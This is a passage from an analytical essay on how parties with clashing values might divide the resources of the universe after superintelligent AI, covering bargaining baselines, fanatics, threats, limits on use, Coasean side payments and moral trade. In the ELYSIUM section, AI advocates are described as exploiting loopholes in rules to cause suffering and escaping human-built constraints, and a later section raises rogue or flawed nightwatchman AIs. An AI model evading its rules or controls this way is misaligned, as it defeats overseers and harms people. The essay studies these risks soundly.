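If nobody uses the resources when talks fail, the heretics get 0 however cruel the fanatics are, so the fanatics gain nothing by being crueler. Nash bargaining that counts everyone's gain separately then gives the fanatics 1 percent. But the two-party version gives them half because their agreement is necessary, so any rule built on this baseline has to take account of a party's size. The baseline also favours any party that would be content with an empty universe, such as one that wants above all to prevent suffering. It is believable only if somebody can keep the resources idle.

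### What happens without the lottery

The simplest repair is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes wins. A few fanatics then have no influence. But in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a majority of 51 percent who agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant for the AI to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Because they are certain to win, they have no reason to give up even a mild pleasure, so the AI hurts the minority as much as it can.

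Human majorities rarely go that far, partly because persecuting half the country risks a civil war, and a majority that barely cares won't take that risk. An AI that nobody can resist removes the risk. But under the pretend lottery, the 51 percent would drop the idea at once, because the 49 percent could otherwise vote for an outcome that ignored the majority completely. The lottery therefore protects people from those who only slightly want to hurt them, but it exposes them to anyone who strongly wants to.

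Adding up everyone's utilities would avoid bargaining, and with it the need for a baseline, but it requires putting different people's utilities on the same scale. Cederborg examines a method that rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. If someone wants exactly one outcome out of a trillion trillion and considers all others equally worthless, their utilities hardly vary, so rescaling multiplies the value of their favourite about a trillion times. An ordinary person likes many outcomes and dislikes many others, so rescaling changes their utilities little, and the person with one wish outvotes everybody on Earth, whatever the wish is.

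Yudkowsky had already considered excluding people. The Arbital entry supposes that 90 percent of humanity, even after reflection, would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that a parliament would not stop them. It suggests letting those who contributed to building the AI approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

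The second attempt would also exclude Cederborg's fanatics. The entry's argument is that people who would override everyone else can't complain when others override them. This is a reasonable answer to an excluded party with no power, but one with power can go to war. The rule also gives the contributors a veto that everyone else has to trust them to use well.

### Allowing only improvements for everyone

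Another proposal keeps the pretend lottery but lets delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligent AI. This rules out the maximum punishment, so the fanatics lose their leverage. The proposal uses this baseline to decide which actions are permitted and a second one for bargaining over them. Cederborg objects that, with billions of people, no action meets the first baseline.

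A small example suggests that this is too pessimistic. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a machine can make twenty more cakes and can also torture people. Each heretic's utility is the cake they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is his own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cake. If the fanatic gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, without any torture, every heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Such deals exist whenever the gains from cooperating outweigh the parties' wish to see each other do badly, and in ordinary life fanatics and heretics do trade.

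The example shows that hostility alone doesn't rule out an agreement, but the agreement may be unfair. The fanatic refuses any deal that gives him fewer than ten of the twenty cakes, so one person in ten takes at least half of the gains.

It also assumes that enough cake will win him over. A stricter fanatic might believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, that an AI which neglects this duty is evil, and that a world run by an evil AI is worse than one with no such AI, however much cake he gets. If one heretic refuses to be punished, no action by the AI can satisfy both the heretic and the fanatic.

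Moving the baseline to an AI that exists but does nothing helps with this fanatic. The evil AI is then already there, so he can't object to a cake because it brings one about. But someone else might hold that a machine that never acts isn't in charge of anything. For that person, the first cake puts an evil AI in charge of the world, so again nothing is permitted.

Cederborg's claim, taken literally, is probably right for all of humanity, since two people with incompatible absolute demands are enough to make it true. It matters much less when the parties are two siblings or ten states, because a drafter can ask each of them whether there is an offer they would accept, and will often find that there is. Economists who say that a reform benefits everyone also tacitly leave out people who want heretics to burn. Leaving such demands out openly, as Cederborg's rule on preferences about a person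 does, is better than loosening the requirement until some deal passes, because loosening it gives the best terms to whoever is barely possible to satisfy.

### Whether fanatics are too rare to matter

Perhaps hardly anyone would still want eternal torture after learning more and thinking longer, in which case the fanatics would have very few votes. Also, evolution may have made animals capable of far more suffering than happiness, but engineers could design minds capable of equal amounts of both. If that brought H close to 1, the fanatics would need half the votes to demand everything.

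Surveys give some reason to doubt that fanatics are rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 passed the quality checks and were kept in the sample. Of those kept, 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave all three of these answers: that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, that the worst people should feel unbearable pain "forever", and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this.

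Those figures are far above the 0.99 percent in Yudkowsky's example, but they measure a milder preference. His fanatics want hell for everyone else, while a respondent could be counted for wanting it for one person in a hundred. Suppose 11 percent of people want hell for a fraction g of humanity and heaven for the rest, and nobody knows in advance who would be punished. With H at 100, the lottery has negative value only if g is above about 9 percent. If g is 1 percent, it is worth 0.89. People who know that the fanatics hate them in particular would value it much less.

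The answers may also be unreliable. The quality checks removed about two thirds of the respondents, so some of those who remained were probably careless too, and agreeing with a statement about hell had no consequences for them. The same caution applies to a study cited in *What is malevolence?*, in which over 16 percent of more than 37,000 people agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer" even if they had to suffer as well.

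Nobody can yet test whether such views would survive reflection. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that some would, because fanatics are certain they are right and resist reconsidering. On present evidence, it seems unlikely that as many as 1 percent of people want hell for everyone else, but quite likely that some do. Such a small share would be reassuring if there is a limit to how bad a hell they could create, but it doesn't help under the rule that permits only improvements for everyone, because one person can block an action.

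### Sincere ill will and threats

The fanatics would punish the heretics even if they gained nothing by it, and both Cederborg and Yudkowsky specify that this wish is not a bargaining tactic. A *threat*, by contrast, is a commitment to do something because another party hates it, in order to win concessions. The party making the threat may have no interest in the act itself.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides can agree that the offer did no harm.

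Carrying out a threat does especially great harm if bad things outweigh good ones. Besides the views mentioned earlier that set no effective limit on how bad things can get, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to views that give suffering more weight than happiness. They add that some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them.

Carrying out threats could cancel the future's value even if it used only a small share of resources. If a fraction e of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and each unit does H times as much harm as it could have done good, then by the earlier formula the future is worth (1 − e) − e·H. With H at 100, using half a percent of resources for threats cancels about half of the future's value, and using 1 percent cancels all of it. The fraction that cancels everything is again 1/(1 + H), which is half of all resources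 if H is 1.

Always giving in would prevent threats from being carried out, but it would transfer resources to whoever is most willing to threaten. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people with good values may be less willing to make threats than others, and so could lose most of what they have even if no one carries out a threat. They are also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. They conclude that preventing threats deserves considerable effort, even if it requires some sacrifice.

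This argument describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied threats in depth and that little public writing exists, since learning about the subject can make threats more likely. The case for caution is still good, because it requires only that some parties would make threats if they could gain by it and that some harms take few resources to inflict.

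Sincere hatred can make a threat more believable. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that people who know a fanatic thinks they are evil will readily believe his threats to kill them and doubt his promises to help. The heretics in Yudkowsky's example would have the same doubt, since they might hand over everything and get hell anyway. That makes the deal less attractive than his arithmetic implies. If hostility gets better terms, a party without strong feelings also has a reason to fake them.

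### Checking whether a demand is a threat

A drafter can begin by asking whether a party would still make the demand if no one minded it. If Bob stopped caring about animals, Alice would have no reason to mistreat them. But a sibling who wants a slaughterhouse in order to sell meat would want it just as much if the vegetarian stopped objecting.

Sincere ill will usually fails this test too, because the fanatics want to punish people who hate being punished. To distinguish it from a threat, we can also ask whether the party would still do it if the other side had nothing to concede.

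| What B wants to do | Would B want it if A didn't mind? | Would B do it if A had nothing to give? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary use of its share | Yes | Yes |
| An act of sincere ill will | No | Yes |
| A threat | No | No |

In the running example, B carries on the objectionable use for its own reasons, so A's objection belongs in the baseline and the equal split fails. If B had announced the use only to get concessions, the baseline should be what A would have without the announcement. The equal split would then pass, and A would owe B nothing for dropping the use, because compensating B would only invite new demands.

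Many cases will be mixed. B might want to spend a tenth of its share on the use for its own sake but, because A is listening, say it will spend half. The tenth is an ordinary use and the rest is a threat, so only the tenth should count towards what B gives up.

B can lie in answer to both questions, so the drafter needs other evidence. B is more credible if it was already doing the thing, or had paid to prepare for it, before it knew that A objected. B is less credible if its plans grow whenever A's offer does, or if it insists that A be able to watch. Asking every party to list its intended uses before anyone reveals an objection would make this easier to judge, although parties that know each other well can guess which uses the others will object to and list those.

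The first question also misses some cruel demands. A fanatic may believe that heretics must burn as a matter of duty, and he would still demand this if they stopped minding. The drafter would have to exclude his demand on other grounds, such as Cederborg's rule.

Refusing to reward a threat takes away the reason for making it. But it doesn't deter someone who sincerely wants to hurt others, and who would act even if nobody ever made concessions. The others need an enforceable agreement that forbids the act, or a way to keep that party from getting the means to do it.

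## Limiting what parties may do with their shares

In the running example, A rejects the equal split because B will put its half to a use that does A 0.8 of harm. A rule against that use removes the harm. A's half is then worth the full 0.707 to A, far more than the 0.1 it expects from the lottery, so A will agree to the rule. B will agree only if it doesn't lose too much by giving up that use.

### What a limit can cost

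Let c be the fraction of its share's value that B loses under the limit, after B moves the resources to their next best use. B's half is then worth (1 − c) × 0.707. B expects 0.5 from the lottery, so it still prefers the split if c is at most 0.293. If c is 0.2, B gets 0.566 and accepts, and the limited split Pareto-dominates the lottery. If c is 0.4, B gets 0.424 and refuses, unless somebody compensates it.

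B will give something up only because its utility is concave. A party with linear utility would refuse even a tiny uncompensated limit. If B's chance of winning and its share are both q, it will accept a c of up to 1 − √q, which is also the formula for the risk of destruction that a party can bear. With a one-in-ten chance, B will accept a c of up to 68 percent. Because a weak party will accept very harsh rules, its agreement is poor evidence that a rule is reasonable.

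Limits are much easier to agree on when each party wants to limit the other. Suppose B also objects to something A does, with the same threshold harm of 0.8, and each loses a fraction c of its share's value by giving up its offending use. Each then gets (1 − c) × 0.707 from the split, compared with 0.1 from the lottery, so both accept any loss up to 86 percent.

The size of c depends on how good B's substitutes are. In Tomasik's dispute over wild animals, some deep ecologists might settle for lifelike robot animals that stop feeling pain when a predator eats them. Those ecologists would lose little from a ban on natural predation, but others would lose more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Tomasik mentions, was glad to know there were predators in his woods even when he didn't see them, and thought robots would satisfy him less.

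If the use is a luxury that B can't yet afford, B loses nothing by accepting the limit. In the earlier example of such a luxury, B would lose only about 2 percent of its utility even if it won everything and had to give up the use. The limit is still worth having because it protects A if B turns out to be richer than expected.

### If the limit also binds the lottery's winner

So far the limit has applied only to the split, while the winner of the lottery could do anything. A fairer comparison applies the same limit to both. With c at 0.2, there are four arrangements to compare:

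| Arrangement | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no limit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lottery, limit on the winner | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Equal split, no limit | −0.093 | 0.707 |
| Equal split, limit on both parties | 0.707 | 0.566 |

A gains 0.607 by moving from the first row to the last. The limit accounts for 0.4 of this gain, which a lottery with the same limit would also provide. Dividing the resources accounts for the other 0.207.

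B also no longer refuses the split at c = 0.4. The limit reduces what the split and the lottery are worth to B by the same fraction, so B gets 0.424 from the split and 0.3 from the lottery. B prefers the split at any c below 1.

B therefore refuses burdensome limits only because it hopes to win everything with no rules attached. The ceiling of 0.293 doesn't apply when an authority can bind whoever wins, as a court dividing an estate can. But B would never choose the limited lottery voluntarily, because it is worth less to B than the unlimited one. After a real fight for total control, nobody would be left to hold the winner to a promise. Splitting the resources would at least leave A with some it could use to enforce the rule.

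### Four ways to word a limit

| Form | Example | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcomes | No torture | B causes a harm that the wording doesn't cover |
| Required consent | No creating a mind that would object to existing | B designs minds that agree to anything |
| Permitted uses | Housing, farming and research only | Harmless new activities stay illegal |
| Case-by-case licences | A committee must approve each painful experiment | The committee is slow, biased or corrupt |

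Tomasik gives an example of the last kind. A robotics company trains its robots with an extremely effective algorithm that also makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses that matter most to it, and far fewer robots suffer.

Whether licences help depends on how A's harm grows with the amount of B's use. In the running example they are useless, because a single licensed use does A the full 0.8 of harm. If harm is proportional to the amount of use, A already prefers the split to the lottery, and licences would only improve the split further. In cases between these two, licences can make A prefer the split. Suppose A's harm is 1.5 times the square root of the amount of use. The plain split is then worth −0.354 to A and the lottery −0.25,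 so A prefers the lottery. If a committee cut B's use by a fifth, the split would be worth −0.242 to A, who would then prefer it to the lottery.

A list of permitted uses leaves B no loopholes, because it bans everything not on the list. But that includes uses nobody has thought of yet. A list that reduces the value of B's share by a tenth now might reduce it by half in a few centuries, when most of what B wants to do is something nobody had thought of when the list was written. B might accept such a list at first, but its reason to break the list would grow over time.

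### How reliable a limit has to be

Any limit may fail, so let ℓ be the probability that B continues the use despite the limit. The limited split is worth 0.707 − 0.8ℓ to A, which is more than the unlimited lottery's 0.1 as long as ℓ is below 0.76. A should therefore prefer a limit that fails three times out of four to no agreement.

The standard is this low because the lottery already gives B an even chance of doing whatever it likes. If any amount of the use does harm D to A, the condition is ℓ < 0.5 + 0.207/D. So however terrible the use is, A does better with a limit than with the lottery if the limit is more likely to hold than to fail.

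The condition is much stricter if the same limit would bind the lottery's winner just as reliably. A then prefers the split only if ℓ × D is below 0.414. That allows a failure rate of about 52 percent in the running example, 4 percent if D is 10, and 0.4 percent if D is 100. So if someone could enforce the limit on the winner too, and the use is extremely bad, a limit that sometimes fails is a reason to prefer the lottery.

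### What even a permissive order has to forbid

Some philosophers have tried to work out how few rules a divided world could have. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that no single community could be the best one for everybody. His utopia is a framework in which people start whatever communities they like, join any that will have them, and leave when they want. Members may accept rules that a state would have no right to impose on them, so a community can be strict, religious or communist even though the framework is libertarian. A central authority stops communities from attacking each other and protects the right to leave. Nozick saw a difficulty with children, who need to know what other ways of life exist but whose parents may have moved away to keep that knowledge from them.

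Scott Alexander works out a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, strict libertarians another, and people trying to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the office. A common government makes only a few rules:

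- Communities may not attack each other, and all of them pay for an army to stop any that try.
- They may not harm each other through side effects such as carbon emissions.
- They may not send each other unwanted media.
- Anyone may leave at any time, with a free ticket, and the army punishes a community that gets in the way.
- Every child takes a class from a government teacher about the other communities and how to reach them, and some strict laws on raising children apply everywhere.

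The first three rules protect communities from each other, while the last two protect people from their own community, mostly by letting them leave. That may be enough for an objector who worries about adults trapped in B's share, but it doesn't address the vegetarian's concern, since animals in a slaughterhouse can't ask to leave.

Exit is also weaker than it looks, even for adults. Americans can already move to another state or to Canada fairly easily, but Alexander admits that hardly any do so for political reasons, because they have homes, friends, families and jobs. Technology could weaken exit further by keeping people who are free to leave from ever wanting to. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) expects religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and then to compete in showing how loyal they are.

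People with a right to leave also need somewhere to go. Alexander's government runs a capital that admits anyone. If the parties divide every resource among themselves and none of them wants B's refugees, the refugees have nowhere to live. So the drafter should set aside a small share for people who leave before the parties divide the rest.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's scenario for this plan ends with everyone receiving a claim on a tiny part of the reachable universe, subject to rules against slavery and torture. One reader worried about giving large regions to religious and secular fanatics. Another answered that the rules would apply to fanatics too, that the plan could add a right to leave, and that living and letting live has worked better than religious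 war. A critic replied that the rules against slavery and torture are vague and far from sufficient.

People in the scenario can also sell their claims. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* describes the result as permanent property rights over cosmic resources, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. A limit on use therefore has to bind later owners too, or B could sell its share to someone who never agreed to the limit.

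### A mind that consents and suffers anyway

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) goes further than Nozick or Alexander and proposes a separate utopia for every person. An AI advocate works out what the person would want on reflection and builds it. A few baseline rules apply everywhere. Nobody may inflict unwanted torture, even if they enjoy inflicting it, and nobody may use a utopia as a weapon. An advocate may create new minds to live in a utopia, but only minds that would enthusiastically agree to exist.

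In a comment on the proposal, Cederborg describes how an advocate could obey these rules and still do something horrible. Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must build his utopia, and that an ethical AI has a duty to punish heretics. Steve, who lives in another utopia, is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not torture anyone, so it designs a new mind, OldSteve, who is the man Steve would have become under certain circumstances. Steve regards him as a version of himself. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents. He suffers terribly because of how his mind works, although nobody does anything to him. The advocate creates many variations of him and keeps them alive for a long time.

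A ban on torture probably doesn't cover OldSteve's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on torture notes that people disagree about how extreme suffering must be to count, and that the practices it describes all presuppose a torturer with control over the victim's body. OldSteve's suffering may be extreme enough, but he has no torturer. A right to leave doesn't help either, because he would take the cause of his suffering with him.

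Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the advocates were far more capable than the AIs enforcing the rules, and he saw no reason to expect that. Cederborg answered that he had already assumed perfect enforcement. Bob's advocate breaks no rule, so better enforcement would not stop it.

Cederborg is right that the enforcers' capability matters only if they must prevent a kind of harm in whatever form it takes, rather than apply a fixed list of prohibitions. Cederborg grants that relative power might matter if some AI were trying to prevent all bad things, but notes that nobody has said how to define that task.

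Roko offered several patches. Enforcers could measure how much of a mind's existence is miserable, as well as asking for its informed consent. That test would protect OldSteve because it measures how he feels, regardless of who caused it. Roko also suggested writing the rules through AI-assisted negotiation, so that they needn't come from humans alone. Cederborg thinks patches are hopeless as long as clever AIs want to hurt people like Steve, because an AI can find gaps that no human could, just as it could escape from a box built by humans. AI negotiators would also still need a baseline, and the pretend lottery showed how much power a reasonable-looking baseline can give to people who want to hurt others.

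Another patch was a "cosmic block", which would prevent the residents of one utopia from learning about another, except through agreed tests such as whether torture is happening there. But the test for torture would miss OldSteve, and the block would keep Steve from finding out about him, so Steve couldn't complain. Roko then proposed that Bob's advocate shouldn't know that Steve exists. Cederborg pointed out that this would mean erasing Bob's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him. The advocate would still believe in punishing heretics and could look for them in the traces Steve had left on other people's lives.

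Roko's most unusual suggestion was to let A prevent a computation by B if A gives up as many resources as B would spend on it. Both amounts are destroyed, so both sides have a reason to negotiate first. Cederborg showed that people who need very little could abuse this. Ten people with equal shares could use nine of those shares to shut down nine people they disliked, and live comfortably on the tenth. Roko answered that the system would have to forbid threats, but the ten might simply want those nine people dead, without making any threat.

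Cederborg's pessimism is well founded for a world with billions of powerful advocates, some of which want to hurt particular people. If a million of those each had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way around the rules, at least one would probably succeed. The pessimism applies less to a division between a few parties with ordinary disagreements. A sibling who sells meat may look for a loophole in a ban on slaughterhouses, but will not design a new kind of suffering just to upset the vegetarian. A limit works best on a party that wants the use for its own sake and has a decent substitute, and worst on a party that wants to hurt the objector, because that party's next best use of its resources is another way to hurt them.

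### Whose theory of suffering the rule adopts

A misery test requires a definition of misery, and the parties may not share one. In its supplement on governing space, the AI Futures Project concedes that even superintelligent AIs might need to think hard about what counts as torture or slavery, and it lists the nature of unpleasant experience among the open problems. The group expects AIs to settle most such questions but acknowledges that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

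In the earlier case, A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B's simulated workers can suffer, and B is sure that they feel nothing. A ban on causing suffering has no effect if B's theory determines what counts as suffering. If A's theory does, B loses its workforce, which may well be worth more than 29 percent of its share. Both parties could therefore agree to the same wording while each expects the other to bear the loss.

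A and B would do better to settle this before signing, by naming the systems the limit covers and agreeing on tests that would change the list. A would have accepted the plain split if it had put the chance of suffering below about 26 percent, so the limit could lapse if evidence lowers the chance below that level. B would then have a reason to help with the research. The tests would have to examine how the workers are built, because B could train them to deny that they suffer.

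With milder harms, the danger is instead that a rule will forbid too much. Roko expects that most people would fill their utopias with other people and put themselves at the top. Someone might want a lair full of adoring companions, who would agree to be there even though other lives would suit them better. Being stuck near the bottom of a hierarchy is arguably a harm. But a rule that prevented the companions from existing would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed and make their creator unhappy. Roko found no clear boundary. A sensible rule would allow a companion who is sometimes a little sad and forbid one who is miserable most of the time, but somebody would have to judge the wide range of cases in between.

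### Checking on a distant share

Parties in different galaxies have to wait for light to arrive before they can check on each other. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to get there, even as radio signals, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to reach home. Within the Milky Way, the same round trip would take about 100,000 years. An ethics committee that had to approve each use of a share from the other side of the galaxy would be too slow for almost any purpose.

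The congress could send inspectors, but Tomasik asks what would stop a galaxy's rulers from destroying them. The congress could require the rulers to prove at the next session that they had left the inspectors alone, but it isn't clear how they could. He thinks it might work better if every galaxy contained all the factions in proportion to their strength, so that they could watch each other locally. One faction might still wipe out the others in some galaxy, and the rest of the supercluster might never be able to confirm it or do anything about it.

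Mixing the parties together also makes them less safe, because attack is easier within one galaxy than between galaxies. A party that worries about invasion therefore wants distance, but one that worries about what its neighbours are doing wants to live among them. The drafter needs to know which worry is stronger before deciding how to place the shares.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short set of rules on the settlers. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would audit computers and large industrial sites, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The rules would forbid colonists to seize other people's property, waste resources in a race to expand, endanger the universe, or create suffering on an astronomical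 scale. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they wished.

The argument for this is strong if the parties are going to spread that far. Punishment would arrive millions of years too late, and might not get past the defences of a galaxy run by a cruel party. Outsiders would also have trouble telling what was going on, because from space a computer running tortured minds probably looks much like one running blissful minds or copies of a particular person.

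But the proposal also concentrates enormous power. If all the nightwatchmen shared a flaw, every colony would be at risk at once. Using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one had a flaw, and one rogue system could be enough to destroy the rest. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless engineers could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. Physical disasters could then no longer spread between galaxies, but victims of cruelty inside a galaxy would lose their protection.

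Surveillance also adds to c. Suppose the limit alone gives B a c of 0.2, and B's dislike of constant inspection adds 0.12. B's half is then worth 0.481 and B refuses, although it would have accepted the limit without the inspection. To reach an agreement, the parties may therefore need to inspect only what the limit requires. A would accept a much larger loss, since it would still prefer the limited split to the lottery if inspection reduced its share's value by as much as 85 percent.

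Tomasik concludes that space is easiest to divide before anyone launches the first probes. At that stage, the parties can still inspect each other's designs, and a party that wants to leave has a reason to accept conditions. But he doubts any arrangement would last forever, because the minds that inherit it may change their values over billions of years.

### Bans on what a minority values most

Limits on what parties may do with their shares can rescue a division that would otherwise fail, but larger parties can also use them to bully a small one. Forethought warns that under majority rule, people could ban activities that they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. In ELYSIUM, Roko likewise expects people to haggle over what rights they have in everyone else's utopias.

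Suppose ten parties have equal odds and equal shares, and the tenth has a favourite use for its share that each of the others finds slightly distasteful, with a threshold harm of 0.001. Banning that use would reduce the value of the tenth party's share by 40 percent, a loss of 0.126, while the other nine would gain a total of 0.009. If they vote, the ban passes by nine to one. Even the tenth party would rather accept the ban than face the lottery, because with one-in-ten odds it will tolerate losing up to 68 percent of its share's value.

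So neither a vote nor the comparison with the lottery prevents this ban, even though it is unnecessary. With ten parties, each of the nine prefers the plain split as long as the harm is below about 0.24, and here it is far below that. A drafter could adopt a limit only when some party would otherwise prefer the lottery, and then choose the least burdensome limit that changes that party's mind. This gives parties a reason to exaggerate their objections, so the drafter would have to look for evidence of what they had previously given up for the same cause.

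The limits on shares also depend on what kind of harm justifies a ban. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle, which forbids little except violence and theft, from a loose one, which also forbids indirect damage to society. Under the loose principle, people can demand a ban on gay marriage by arguing that it spreads disease, or on religious schools by arguing that they produce hate crimes. These arguments never end, and the stronger side usually gets its way. But the strict principle is too narrow for dividing resources unless it protects the beings inside a share as well as the neighbours. It would then forbid torturing a mind that one has created, which is violence on any reasonable reading, but still allow worshipping a god that people elsewhere object to.

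Small bans also add up. If each takes a fifth of whatever value B has left, B will accept one but not two, since two would reduce the value of its half to 0.453. A party that signs a division in which others can add bans later therefore accepts a loss it can't calculate. But the nightwatchmen would need some way to receive new rules, for example if someone discovered a new means of destroying the universe. Forethought also considers letting people vote for new prohibitions, and admits that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress. One way to protect small parties is to let the majority add rules only against dangers that cross from one share into another. Any other new ban would need the consent of the parties that have to give something up.

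## Paying a party to give up a use

If a limit reduces the value of B's share by 40 percent, B prefers the lottery to an equal split. But A gains so much from the limit that it can give B some of its own share in exchange for B's agreement and still benefit. This is a *side payment*, which can also consist of money, votes or any other concession B values.

### What B would charge

After giving up the use, B values a share t at (1 − c)√t, where c is still the fraction of value it loses. B prefers a deal to the lottery if its share is more than 0.25/(1 − c)². If the parties would otherwise split the resources equally without restrictions, which is worth 0.707 to B, the threshold doubles to 0.5/(1 − c)².

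| If there is no deal | B's loss (c) | Smallest share B accepts | Value to A of what remains | Value to A of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery | 0.2 | 0.391 | 0.781 | 0.1 |
| Even lottery | 0.4 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.1 |
| Unrestricted equal split | 0.2 | 0.781 | 0.468 | −0.093 |
| Unrestricted equal split | 0.4 | None | – | −0.093 |

If the baseline is the unrestricted split and c is 0.4, A cannot pay B enough to give up the use. Even if A gave B everything, B would have only 0.6, compared with 0.707 if it refused.

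These amounts are the least B would accept, and B may hold out for more. With the lottery as the baseline and c at 0.4, A gains from any deal that leaves it more than 1 percent of the resources, so B could end up with anything from 69 to 99 percent. The Nash bargaining rule used earlier would give B about 87 percent. A's position is even weaker if the baseline is the unrestricted split. A would rather own nothing in a world without the use than own half of a world with it, so it would give up its whole share if B insisted.

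Transferring shares is also an inefficient way to compensate B. As A hands over more, A loses more from each further piece and B gains less. Suppose the baseline is the unrestricted split and c is 0.2, so B loses 0.141 on its half. If A can offer a concession on another matter that gives B 0.15 and loses A only 0.05, the parties can keep equal shares, and A ends up with 0.657 instead of 0.468. A concession worth 0.3 to B would make the deal possible at c = 0.4, which no transfer of shares could do. So before discussing shares, a drafter should find out what else each party wants from the other.

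### Coase's farmer and rancher

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) made the classic argument for settling such conflicts by payment. Most economists at the time thought that a factory should pay for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours, directly or through a tax, or move away. Coase replied that the harm is reciprocal. The smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it harms the factory, so somebody has to decide which harm to allow.

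His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, and three destroy 6. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to remove it, and he gives up that $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him at least $3 more than his other costs. The law therefore determines who pays whom without changing the size of the herd.

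Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm more cheaply. Suppose the farmer makes a $2 profit from a field, and the rancher has to pay $3 for the crops his cattle destroy there. Both would gain if the rancher paid the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted.

All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase calls very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the others keep to it. Medema (2020) writes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used costless bargaining as a "convenient fiction" to expose mistakes in the usual theory. Textbooks differ on how useful the result is. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) list six that treat it as a curiosity with little practical value for environmental problems.

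### Why the starting rights matter

In the running example, Coase's conclusion can fail even if bargaining is free. Suppose the parties start with equal shares and c is 0.4. If B has a right to the use, A can't afford to buy it out, so the use continues. If A has a right to be free of the use, B would have to buy A's permission. To agree, A would need √s − 0.8 to be at least 0.707, but even all the resources would give it only 0.2, so the use stops. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes are due only to the initial right.

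If c is 0.2, the use stops in both cases, as Coase would predict. His conclusion holds in this example as long as c is below 0.293.

In the cattle example, a dollar is worth the same to the farmer and the rancher however many dollars they have, but A and B compensate each other with the resources they are dividing, and how much either will give up depends on how much it already has. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) make this point in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* about two neighbours, Taney, who likes noise, and Marshall, who likes silence. Whoever has the legal right is richer for it, and may therefore want to keep more of what he likes. Even with free bargaining, the neighbourhood could be louder if the law favours Taney than if it favours Marshall.

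A drafter therefore can't treat the initial rights as a formality for the parties to sort out later. The bigger the part the use plays in both parties' lives, the more the initial rights matter.

### Trade between people with different morals

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made their change alone, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

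People can trade even when they hold opposite views. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would do better by sending the money to Oxfam, which they both support. Two parties dividing resources might similarly agree not to spend part of their shares opposing each other.

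Ord also compares payment with drawing lots. Two people could achieve more by working together on one project than separately on two, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They could toss a coin, or one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity the joiner chooses. In Ord's example, both people do better with payment than with the coin toss, and he expects this to hold in general unless the value of the payments changes steeply as they grow. The square root in the running example does change steeply, so A should pay in something other than shares if it can.

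Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Victoria can't watch Paul at every meal, but they could check on each other once a year and end the deal if either has cheated. They could also put money in escrow, which either would forfeit by breaking the agreement.

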